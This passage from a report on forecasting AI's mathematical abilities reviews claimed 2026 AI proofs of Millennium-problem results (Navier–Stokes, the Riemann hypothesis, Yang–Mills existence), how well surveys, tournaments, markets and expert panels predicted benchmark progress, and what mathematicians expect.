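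OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a blowup can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and has an outside force acting on it. The official problem allows such a force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts any of four results. Two are proofs that the motion always stays smooth, and the other two, which permit an outside force, are proofs that it can break down. The force has to be smooth, since otherwise an infinite push could trivially produce an infinite speed.

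OpenAI's proof did not settle whether a blowup can happen without any force. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a 79-page paper in which they claimed to settle this harder question. They did not release a file of numerical data needed for a key step, so outsiders could not fully check the claim.

#### Whether the proof is correct

The main evidence that OpenAI's proof is correct is its Lean version. Gómez-Serrano told NPR that the code passed the check as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree the result was correct. As with any formal proof, people still have to check that the code matches the problem.

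Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found a different mismatch. According to the team's October study, the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in OpenAI's 166-page paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

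If Hansen is right, the mismatch doesn't affect the survey task, because one correct proof is enough. But it means the Lean check provides no assurance that the steps in the written paper are correct.

#### How much people helped

OpenAI's attempt began on 1 September, when the company heard rumors that others had solved two Millennium problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and obtained a result. OpenAI then put about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced a proof after 88 hours, and another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean.

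NPR estimates that the Navier–Stokes work cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices. The survey task sets no limit on cost.

The attempt closely resembles the survey task, since OpenAI gave its system a list of open problems and the system solved one. It is unclear whether people contributed after that. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the agents autonomous but says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The system probably satisfied the condition if the mathematicians only started the agents and gave them more computing power, but it did not if they suggested ideas for the proof or told the agents which approaches to abandon.

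The decision to start with the Euler equations lies somewhere between the two. A strict reader could count it as human input, but practising on an easier version of a problem is a standard mathematical strategy, and obvious enough that the agents might well have tried it by themselves.

The origin of the ideas is also in dispute. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on related equations with AI tools, including OpenAI's, and Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. He told NPR that he had a lot of circumstantial evidence for this, and that the agents might have had the information even if OpenAI's staff did not. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and says an internal investigation found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system.

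No outside investigator has settled the matter. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had help from the work of two mathematicians, and the case that they worked autonomously is much weaker. Even if he is wrong, OpenAI learned from the rumor that a solution might be within reach, though this probably helped the company decide where to spend money more than it helped the agents find a proof.

AI has arguably completed the open-problem task. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by publishing every instruction its staff gave the agents.

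### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is more famous and has passed more thorough checks, but it fits the survey task less well. The hypothesis is Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. If it is true, the number of primes below any given number stays as close as possible to a standard estimate.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

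The volunteers first checked the statement of the hypothesis, which was easier than usual because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained it. Experts had examined that version before Alpöge's proof existed. Two independent tools then confirmed that his code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, so the result was unlikely to have come from one faulty computer.

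They also considered whether the proof might exploit a flaw in Lean itself. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted an exported copy of the proof, which could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument if the usual foundations of mathematics are sound. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

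An undetected error is therefore very unlikely. Journal referees normally have no comparable protection against mistakes, though they usually understand the argument much better. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford, said no human yet fully understands the proof.

The proof does not clearly complete the survey task because Alpöge helped produce it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including some that Alpöge says he has not mastered. In a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that Claude "far outpaced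 me near the finish line".

Choosing the approach is the kind of input that the survey ruled out. It may have been a small part of the work, but a good choice can save years of failed attempts. To find out how much it mattered, a lab could give the same version of Claude only the hypothesis, with no access to Alpöge's work, and see whether it found a proof. The result would still help in judging the 2023 forecast, because if Claude could do most of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, it might well do all of it on an easier problem from the list.

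### Part of the Yang–Mills problem

A third claim covers only half of a Millennium problem. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a rigorous sense. To win the prize, a mathematician must also prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles.

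Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists, asked by OpenAI to review the claim, accepted it on 10 November. They checked that the roughly million-line Lean code stated the right problem. The committee published the code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members said they did not claim to fully understand.

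The proof gives no insight into the mass gap. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official problem, called the proof a very important milestone but guessed that a solution to the mass gap was still far off. The proof doesn't count as solving a Millennium problem, though many mathematicians would probably have thought the existence question alone deserved a place on such a list.

### Why the prize rules do not settle the question

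The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded a prize for any of these results. Its rules require a solution to appear in a qualifying publication and gain general acceptance among mathematicians, and at least two years must pass after publication. No proof from 2026 could therefore have qualified by December of that year.

In September Clay said that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be deliberately slow. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. Clay also moved the Riemann hypothesis from its list of unsolved problems to its list of active problems, according to HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that Clay's president, Martin Bridson, said the institute had not decided whether to award the Riemann prize, because the rules dated from "a pre-AI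 era".

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says that the prize rules still rest on valid principles, which concern correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. The survey task requires only a solution, so a correct proof that nobody understands would complete it, even if Clay never awarded the prize.

### Scoring the forecasts

Assuming exponential curves is the simplest way to estimate the chance that the 2023 forecasts gave to these results. The forecasts gave publishable theorems an even chance within 22 years, which implies a chance of 1 − 2^(−3/22), or about 9%, within three years. The table shows the same calculation for all three tasks, along with the Brier scores (always answering 50% would score 0.25).

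| Task | Years to a 50% chance | Chance within three years | Verdict in December 2026 | Score if done | Score if not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | Less than 10 | More than 19% | Met | Less than 0.66 | More than 0.04 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem | 27 | 7% | Arguably met | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 22 | 9% | Not shown | 0.83 | 0.01 |

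These chances are only an illustration, because a minority who expected quick success could have raised the early part of the real pooled forecasts. Two published forecasts provide a rough check. The pooled forecasts were 10% for both HLMI by 2027 and FAOL by 2037, and exponential curves with the same 50% years give 11% and 10%. If the mathematical forecasts have a similar shape, the figures in the table are probably not far off. Anyone could calculate better ones from the anonymized responses.

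The researchers' overall score depends heavily on whether AI has solved an open problem without more human input, which depends on what OpenAI's mathematicians told their agents in September. If the Putnam forecast's 50% year was exactly ten years away, the least favorable case, and the theorem task counts as not done, the average score for the three tasks is 0.51 if AI has solved such a problem, which is much worse than answering 50% every time. If it has not, the average is 0.22, which is slightly better than answering 50% every time.

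A verdict of "met" on the open problem would strongly favor a rival forecaster who had given it a 50% chance within three years, because that result would be about seven times as likely under the rival's forecast as under the researchers'. If the theorem task also turned out to be done, the evidence would be stronger, but by much less than another factor of five or six, because the two results probably have a common cause.

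The gap between the two forecasts was within the margin of error, so the respondents as a group may have had no firm view about which task AI would do first. The open problem seems to have come first, but that doesn't establish that researchers also misjudged which kind of mathematics is harder for AI.

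## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and benchmark predictions

AI Impacts set no date for judging whether its mathematical tasks had become feasible, so scoring its respondents' forecasts means arguing about what "autonomously" meant. Forecasting tournament organizers try to settle such arguments in advance by publishing each question with a closing date and a rule for deciding the answer. For example, the answer might be the highest score that any eligible AI system has reached on a particular test by 30 June.

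Organizers score the participants, usually with the Brier score, so people find out how wrong they were and can improve. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that about 1.5% of the volunteers in such tournaments are superforecasters, and that combining forecasts improved accuracy, giving scores of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for ordinary participants (lower is better). Many organizers also let participants revise their forecasts as news arrives and ask for written reasons, which show whether someone was right by luck.

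However, questions with clear answers are often narrower than what people want to know. A test score is easy to check, but scoring well on a test is not the same as doing research. Questions closer to research are harder to settle, even with a deadline. In January 2026 a forecaster predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by the summer she thought the prediction had clearly failed, but when she scored it, the answer was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

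### The MATH benchmark

MATH is a benchmark of problems from high-school mathematics contests, created by the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley. In August 2021, Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score an AI system would have achieved on it by 30 June in each of the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to their accuracy, and competed for a prize pool of $5,000 per question. Steinhardt describes the results in *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022).

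The best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and a little over 50% for June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much by 2025, because most people would score below 50%. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so AI systems had made almost four years of expected progress in one year.

The 2022 score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google happened to release on the day the question closed. If Google had released it a day later, the official result would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecast for 2025 would still have been three years late.

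Part of the error may have come from Hypermind's software, which limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record whose software did not have this limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the MATH score in 2026 would be higher than the score Minerva reached in 2022. Eli Lifland, who took part on Hypermind and published his own forecasts, commented that better software would probably not have prevented his error either.

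Forecasts for the next round were much more accurate. By June 2023 the best eligible score on the MATH dataset was 69.6%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that Steinhardt's own forecast from July 2022 was slightly too high, with the result at his 41st percentile. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, the median forecast was also too high, at 76.3% (*What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*). The middle half of the probability lay between 70.7% and 79.5%, so the result fell just below this range.

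Whether these forecasts overestimated progress depends on a rule about training data. The paper that reported the 69.6% score also described a technique that added about ten points but used data the rules did not allow. With those points, the score would have been about 80%, slightly above the Metaculus median.

Metaculus users also predicted the best MATH score by the start of 2025. According to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), their final median was 95.05% and the result was 94.8%. However, users could revise their forecasts until the last day, and OpenAI had announced a score of about 95% months earlier, so judging the crowd's foresight would require the median from 2021 or 2022.

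### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), mainly to find out whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could change each other's minds. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. Each group of superforecasters then joined a group of experts for another debate, after which everyone could revise their forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, compared with about 16 minutes for the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

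The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. As yes-or-no forecasts, these have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

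Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about the risks of AI, had already disagreed in public about the same event. Christiano set out their predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He gave an 8% chance that an AI system built before the contest would reach gold between 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that the capability would exist by the end of 2025. They bet no money but agreed beforehand on how much credit the winner should get.

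Gold was twice as likely under Yudkowsky's forecast as under Christiano's, so a gold medal should double the credibility of Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's, a gain of one "bit". If AI had failed, Christiano's view would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because failure was likely under both forecasts (92% under Christiano's and 84% under Yudkowsky's). A commenter objected that a factor of two was far too much, since neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano agreed that observers could reasonably change their minds by less.

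Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won, but part of Christiano's argument held up. He was more confident that AI would fail on the hardest problem, usually the sixth, giving it only a 4% chance of success. The systems that won gold in 2025 did not solve the sixth problem. He had said in advance that gold without the hardest problems would change his views in the same direction, but by less than solving them would.

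The choice of problems also helped the AI systems. Five correct solutions were just enough for gold, and Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. The sixth was much harder. If the organizers had set two very hard problems instead of one, the forecasts of 2.3% and 8% might have looked sensible at the end of 2025, even though AI's abilities would have been the same.

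In 2022, a market on the question at Manifold, a website where people bet with play money, produced a forecast much higher than the experts' and far closer to the outcome. But one trader reported pushing the price down from 58% to 40%, and a price that one person can move that far is weak evidence of what a crowd believed. A later commenter also noted that the market had behaved oddly at first.

### FrontierMath

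When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in late 2024, AI systems could solve about 2% of its problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a paper partly about AI in mathematics by one of the people who worked on the hardest problems, recalls a feeling that the systems would stay below 5% for years. It reports that they reached 10% to 25% within months.

AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, then asked its readers to predict several scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Most of the 421 respondents had some experience working on or studying AI. Half predicted HLMI by 2030, and as a group they expected it much sooner than respondents to the AI Impacts surveys did.

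| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Best score after OpenAI announced o3 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | No new score | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | No new score | 62% | 82% |

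The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly because two errors cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, the median made afterwards was about 10% above it, and the combined figure fell between the two. The later group also started from a generous baseline, because o3's score of 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, whereas Epoch AI's highest score for the model was 18.7%.

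Respondents judged their own uncertainty fairly well. They could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For FrontierMath, 76.5% of these ranges contained the result, compared with only 57.7% for the combined revenue of three AI companies.

The Epoch AI analyst who wrote up the results had been too optimistic about FrontierMath himself. He had expected AI to clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025 and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. About three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, so an AI that could solve most of these would score about 75%. He now thinks a problem's level is a poor guide to whether AI can solve it, because AI can guess some of the answers.

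The forecast for 2026 was less successful. The Manifold market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* copies a question from AI Digest's 2026 survey about the hardest part of FrontierMath. In May 2026, traders gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year, and the most likely range was 60–70%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, although Epoch AI had by then corrected the problem set. The market's rules allow for a new version of the set if it is about as difficult.

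### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most tournaments end after a few months. In June 2025 FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to the same people every month and is due to continue until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, including highly cited computer scientists, economists and staff at the leading AI companies. FRI also surveys about 60 superforecasters and over a thousand members of the public. Panelists give probabilities or ranges and explain their reasoning.

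LEAP avoids two of the weaknesses of the AI Impacts surveys because FRI chooses its experts individually and can track how their views change, whereas AI Impacts mostly compares different people from one round to the next. One weakness of LEAP's approach is that the panel depends on who FRI thinks is an expert and who agrees to answer questions every month.

Two of LEAP's early questions concerned mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025 on the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. The median estimate was 60% by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

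OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about a year later. If the chance had been spread evenly over the period to 2040, a 60% forecast would have implied only about a 4% chance in the first year. The experts may have expected most of the chance to come later, which would make the figure lower. This forecast is easier to score than the AI Impacts forecast for famous open problems because it requires only substantial help from AI, so nobody has to establish what OpenAI's mathematicians told their agents. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also count under this wording. However, the official answer may take years if it depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute accepting a solution.

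FRI also asked about FrontierMath. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would "saturate" it by the end of 2030, meaning that scores would be too high for the test to remain useful. AI scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in 2026, so this seems to have happened four years before that date.

Other forecasts also looked too slow. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the fourth round, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best AI result at the time was 1.5 hours, and FRI reports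 median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. Before the round closed, an Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The panelists have changed their views slowly. In the same round, they again forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Compared with their 2025 forecasts, the experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39.

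#### The dispute over the three scenarios

LEAP's best-known result comes from a question about three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. FRI asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, in December 2030, that each scenario was the closest match to reality. It at first reported the answers as the probabilities experts gave the scenarios themselves, with 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. Readers pointed out that the question had not asked for those probabilities.

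A percentage of panelists is different from a probability. Suppose one expert is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, while another sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, but only the first is certain that most panelists will reject the scenario. Readers therefore cannot work out the experts' probabilities from their answers.

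A second problem was that the closest of the three scenarios may still be a poor match for what happens. Even if the rapid scenario had a 23% chance of coming closest, that would not mean a 23% chance that everything in it happens. FRI accepted the criticism and now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

FRI used this kind of question because no one can look up whether progress was "rapid" as they could a test score. A panel vote gives the question a definite answer, but it also means that forecasters are partly predicting how the panelists will vote. This problem did not affect the mathematical questions above, which were about events.

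FRI's summary of a later round also drew criticism from Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters. The summary claimed that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the best human forecasters by 2028 on a test called ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the full report gives a very different account. LEAP's headline figures are therefore best read alongside the wording of the questions.

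### Whether forecasting skill or subject knowledge helped more

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allows the best comparison of superforecasters and experts, because both groups answered the same questions at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities each group gave to AI developments that later occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
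| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, by a factor of two to four. If the outcomes were independent, together they would favor the experts by about 65 to one. But all four depended on the rapid improvement of language models, so the evidence is much weaker.

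Across all 38 XPT questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, partly because the experts did worse on climate technology. Both groups expected too much progress there, but the experts were further from the truth. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Experts may tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field, which would make them more accurate when progress is fast and less accurate when it is slow. Their advantage on AI may therefore partly reflect optimism as well as knowledge.

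Knowledge of recent results clearly mattered, though. In the first stage of the XPT, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva had already reached 50%, and AI passed 55% by June 2023. Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters failed to anticipate Minerva, which came out close to when the first forecasts were due, and that the experts may have done better simply because they heard about it in time. After debating with the experts, the superforecasters gave much higher final forecasts, which suggests that they had mostly lacked information rather than skill.

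Steinhardt ranked himself and the Metaculus users about equal first in forecasting 2023 benchmark results, ahead of the XPT experts, the XPT superforecasters and Hypermind. He knew the subject and had practiced forecasting, and he thinks the practice led him to allow for a wider range of outcomes than the other experts did. But he was judging his own forecasts, and he had only two results to judge by, one of which was for MMLU.

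He had reached a different conclusion a year earlier, when he guessed that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. He suggests that effort may explain the difference. The opinions he had in mind in 2022 came from casual conversations, while the experts in 2023 wrote down numbers and could win some money. Experts willing to register a forecast may also be better at forecasting. If he is right, the AI Impacts respondents, who typed their answers quickly and had nothing to gain from accuracy, probably fall somewhere between those two groups.

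Expertise in AI did not guarantee accurate forecasts. Alexander Wei was Steinhardt's doctoral student before he worked on OpenAI's gold-medal system. In a post quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, he recalls predicting in 2021 that AI would score 30% on MATH by July 2025, and thinking everyone else was too optimistic. He told Sequoia Capital, in *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, that in his first week at OpenAI he still thought gold in 2025 was "really unlikely".

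Other ways of grouping forecasters made little difference. In LEAP's first three rounds, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar answers. Only 7.8% of the comparisons between these groups were statistically significant, and about 5% would be by chance alone. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Combining forecasts made a larger difference. In the XPT, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, while the best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

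### Why the forecasts missed

#### Reliance on past trends

The first MATH forecasts, made in 2021, were too low, apparently because forecasters stayed close to the current score of 6.9%. One XPT participant, commenting on Steinhardt's analysis, suspected that Hypermind had encouraged this by showing current scores on its charts. Forecasts can also be too low when people extend an old trend and progress speeds up, but these forecasters had hardly any trend to extend, because researchers had only just released the benchmark and had tested few models on it.

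Forecasters could have looked at how scores had changed on other new benchmarks. A commenter on Steinhardt's first analysis noted that scores on LAMBADA, a language test, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. This should have made forecasters less sure that MATH scores would rise slowly, although one example does not establish a pattern.

Evidence also suggests that forecasters used trends too little. In the XPT, simply extending the current trend did better than individual forecasters, although many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, which favors this method. In the AI Digest survey, respondents underestimated the Cybench score more seriously than any other benchmark score. Epoch AI read their reasons and found that many had not extended the trend at all and had mainly remarked on how hard the test was.

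#### Unforeseen training methods

New methods are the most convincing explanation for the Olympiad result. In 2022, Christiano and the people who replied to him mostly discussed programs that could mechanically work through certain kinds of problems, such as geometry and inequalities. OpenAI's 2025 system was a language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary English. Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said the result did not come from a "narrow, task-specific methodology". OpenAI has an interest in presenting its methods as general, but the system clearly was not the kind of program the 2022 commenters had in mind.

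A forecaster can allow for progress without predicting which methods will produce it. Before the 2023 MATH result, Steinhardt listed several possible improvements and estimated how much each might add. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, and the actual gain was slightly larger. He had overlooked that newer models would learn from more data, and he had not expected all the improvements on his list to happen. His final forecast was still good because he had left room for a large gain. Similarly, Yudkowsky did not explain how AI would win gold at the Olympiad, and his higher forecast partly reflected his view that the future is hard to predict.

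#### Effort directed at the benchmark

Scores can also jump because a laboratory starts working on a problem it had ignored. Christiano noted that companies had invested little in theorem proving, so past progress was weak evidence of what a serious attempt might achieve. He also said that if AI won gold, he would put more weight on engineering effort as a cause of sudden progress.

This explanation fits the MATH results well. Google trained Minerva on a large amount of mathematical text, and the 2023 record came from a paper in which researchers adapted GPT-4 to mathematics. The explanation fits the Olympiad less well if OpenAI's description of its methods is accurate, although OpenAI still had a team working towards gold.

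Forecasters who counted on this kind of effort were sometimes too optimistic. In the AI Digest survey, some respondents predicted high scores on SWE-bench Verified because they knew that companies were training their models to do well on it, but the median forecast was seven points too high. Tournament organizers could test the explanation by asking for two forecasts of each score, one assuming that a leading laboratory prioritizes the benchmark and one assuming that none does.

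## What mathematicians themselves expect

Nobody appears to have surveyed a large group of mathematicians about when AI will be able to do their work, as AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers. The evidence is mainly what individual mathematicians have written or told interviewers, and few of them gave dates. Those who did mostly expected AI to do research long before 2045, the year AI researchers gave for AI to prove publishable theorems. Several also said in 2026 that progress had been faster than they expected.

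### Epoch AI's interviews

Epoch AI interviewed four mathematicians around the time it launched FrontierMath in late 2024: the Fields medalists Terence Tao, Timothy Gowers and Richard Borcherds, and Evan Chen, an expert on the Mathematical Olympiad. All four said that AI could in principle take over mathematical research completely.

Borcherds expected AI to overtake people at research in "about ten years or so", or around 2034. He reached this figure by ruling out the next year and saying it would almost certainly happen within the next hundred. Ten years is ten times the lower limit and a tenth of the upper one, so he may have picked the middle of a very wide range.

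Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years, a period that has not yet passed, because people would first need a lot of experience working alongside it. He thought full automation might be possible within a decade if someone invested on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

Tao also predicted that in around five years, mathematicians would be able to explain a proof to a program that would help them formalize it. This happened sooner. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Gowers reported in July 2026 that he had just used an AI system to formalize a complicated paper without needing to know any Lean.

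### Daniel Litt's bet

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is known for pushing back against AI hype. When AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, he commented that an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon, and Willison reproduced the comment. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis sixteen months later.

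Litt had already made a related bet in March 2025 with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, which makes training environments for AI systems. Litt wagered that by 2030 AI would not be able to produce papers as good as the best few of 2025, working autonomously and at a cost comparable to a human expert's. He gave Besiroglu three-to-one odds, which made sense only if he thought Besiroglu had less than a one in four chance of winning.

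Daniel Litt wrote in February 2026 that in early 2025 he had expected AI to match some of the best mathematicians' work by 2040, but not by 2030. He had since changed his mind about 2030, writing, "I now expect to lose this bet" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026).

*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the bet's terms in more detail. The papers must be in number theory and as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals. The AI gets no detailed guidance and can use up to $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt decides who has won, and has said he will lean towards Besiroglu if the outcome is unclear. He understands the bet to require a repeatable ability, but said that one autonomous proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis would probably be enough.

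The bet runs until March 2030 and appears to still be open. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't clearly settle it, because Alpöge chose the approach. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes was outside number theory and, by NPR's estimate, cost at least 60 times the bet's limit. In the play-money market that Besiroglu opened on the bet, traders gave him a 56% chance of winning in December 2025 and 63% in April 2026, before either result.

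These terms are close to those of the AI Impacts publishable-theorem task, but the bet covers only one field and limits the cost. In February 2026, Litt therefore thought AI would more likely than not do something similar by a date about 15 years earlier than the one the AI researchers gave. However, the researchers answered in 2023, so he had seen more than two years of progress that they had not.

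### What mathematicians forecast in 2026

Jeremy Avigad, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, directs an institute that helps mathematicians use AI and formal proof. In March, he wrote in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI "will soon be able to prove theorems better than we can", but he gave no date. He based the claim partly on the First Proof results and partly on how quickly AI had progressed, from almost no ability to prove theorems to research-level proofs in less than four years.

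In May, Gowers tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on questions from his own field. He compared one result, which took the model under two hours, to "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD", as quoted in Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (2026). In July, he wrote that AI would eventually be better than people at solving problems, and perhaps also at posing them and building theories. He thought this might happen within two or three years, but hoped mathematicians might "get lucky" and have quite a bit longer.

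According to Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational really*, Gowers has been describing a future of mathematics without mathematicians since 1999 and believes it is very likely. The speed of progress did surprise him.

In July, a day after receiving the Fields Medal and announcing that he would join OpenAI's safety team, Jacob Tsimerman was confident that "very shortly AI will become robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do", as reported in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Yu Deng, who won the medal at the same time, predicted that AI would help mathematicians instead of replacing them. Neither gave a date.

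In early August Tsimerman helped organize a meeting of about 40 people at OpenAI's offices. He wanted mathematicians to discuss education and research in a future where AI is "robustly superhuman" at research mathematics, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026).

Most of Tao's public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians that July was not a forecast, though it could easily pass for one. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on the lecture, Tao (2026) asks readers to assume that AI will reasonably soon manage a reasonable share of research tasks. He says he is not asking them to believe it. He made one prediction in the lecture, that mathematicians were "very, very close" to seeing a major result that a program had verified but no human could explain. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems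 to have fulfilled that prediction within four months, since James Maynard said that nobody yet fully understood the proof.

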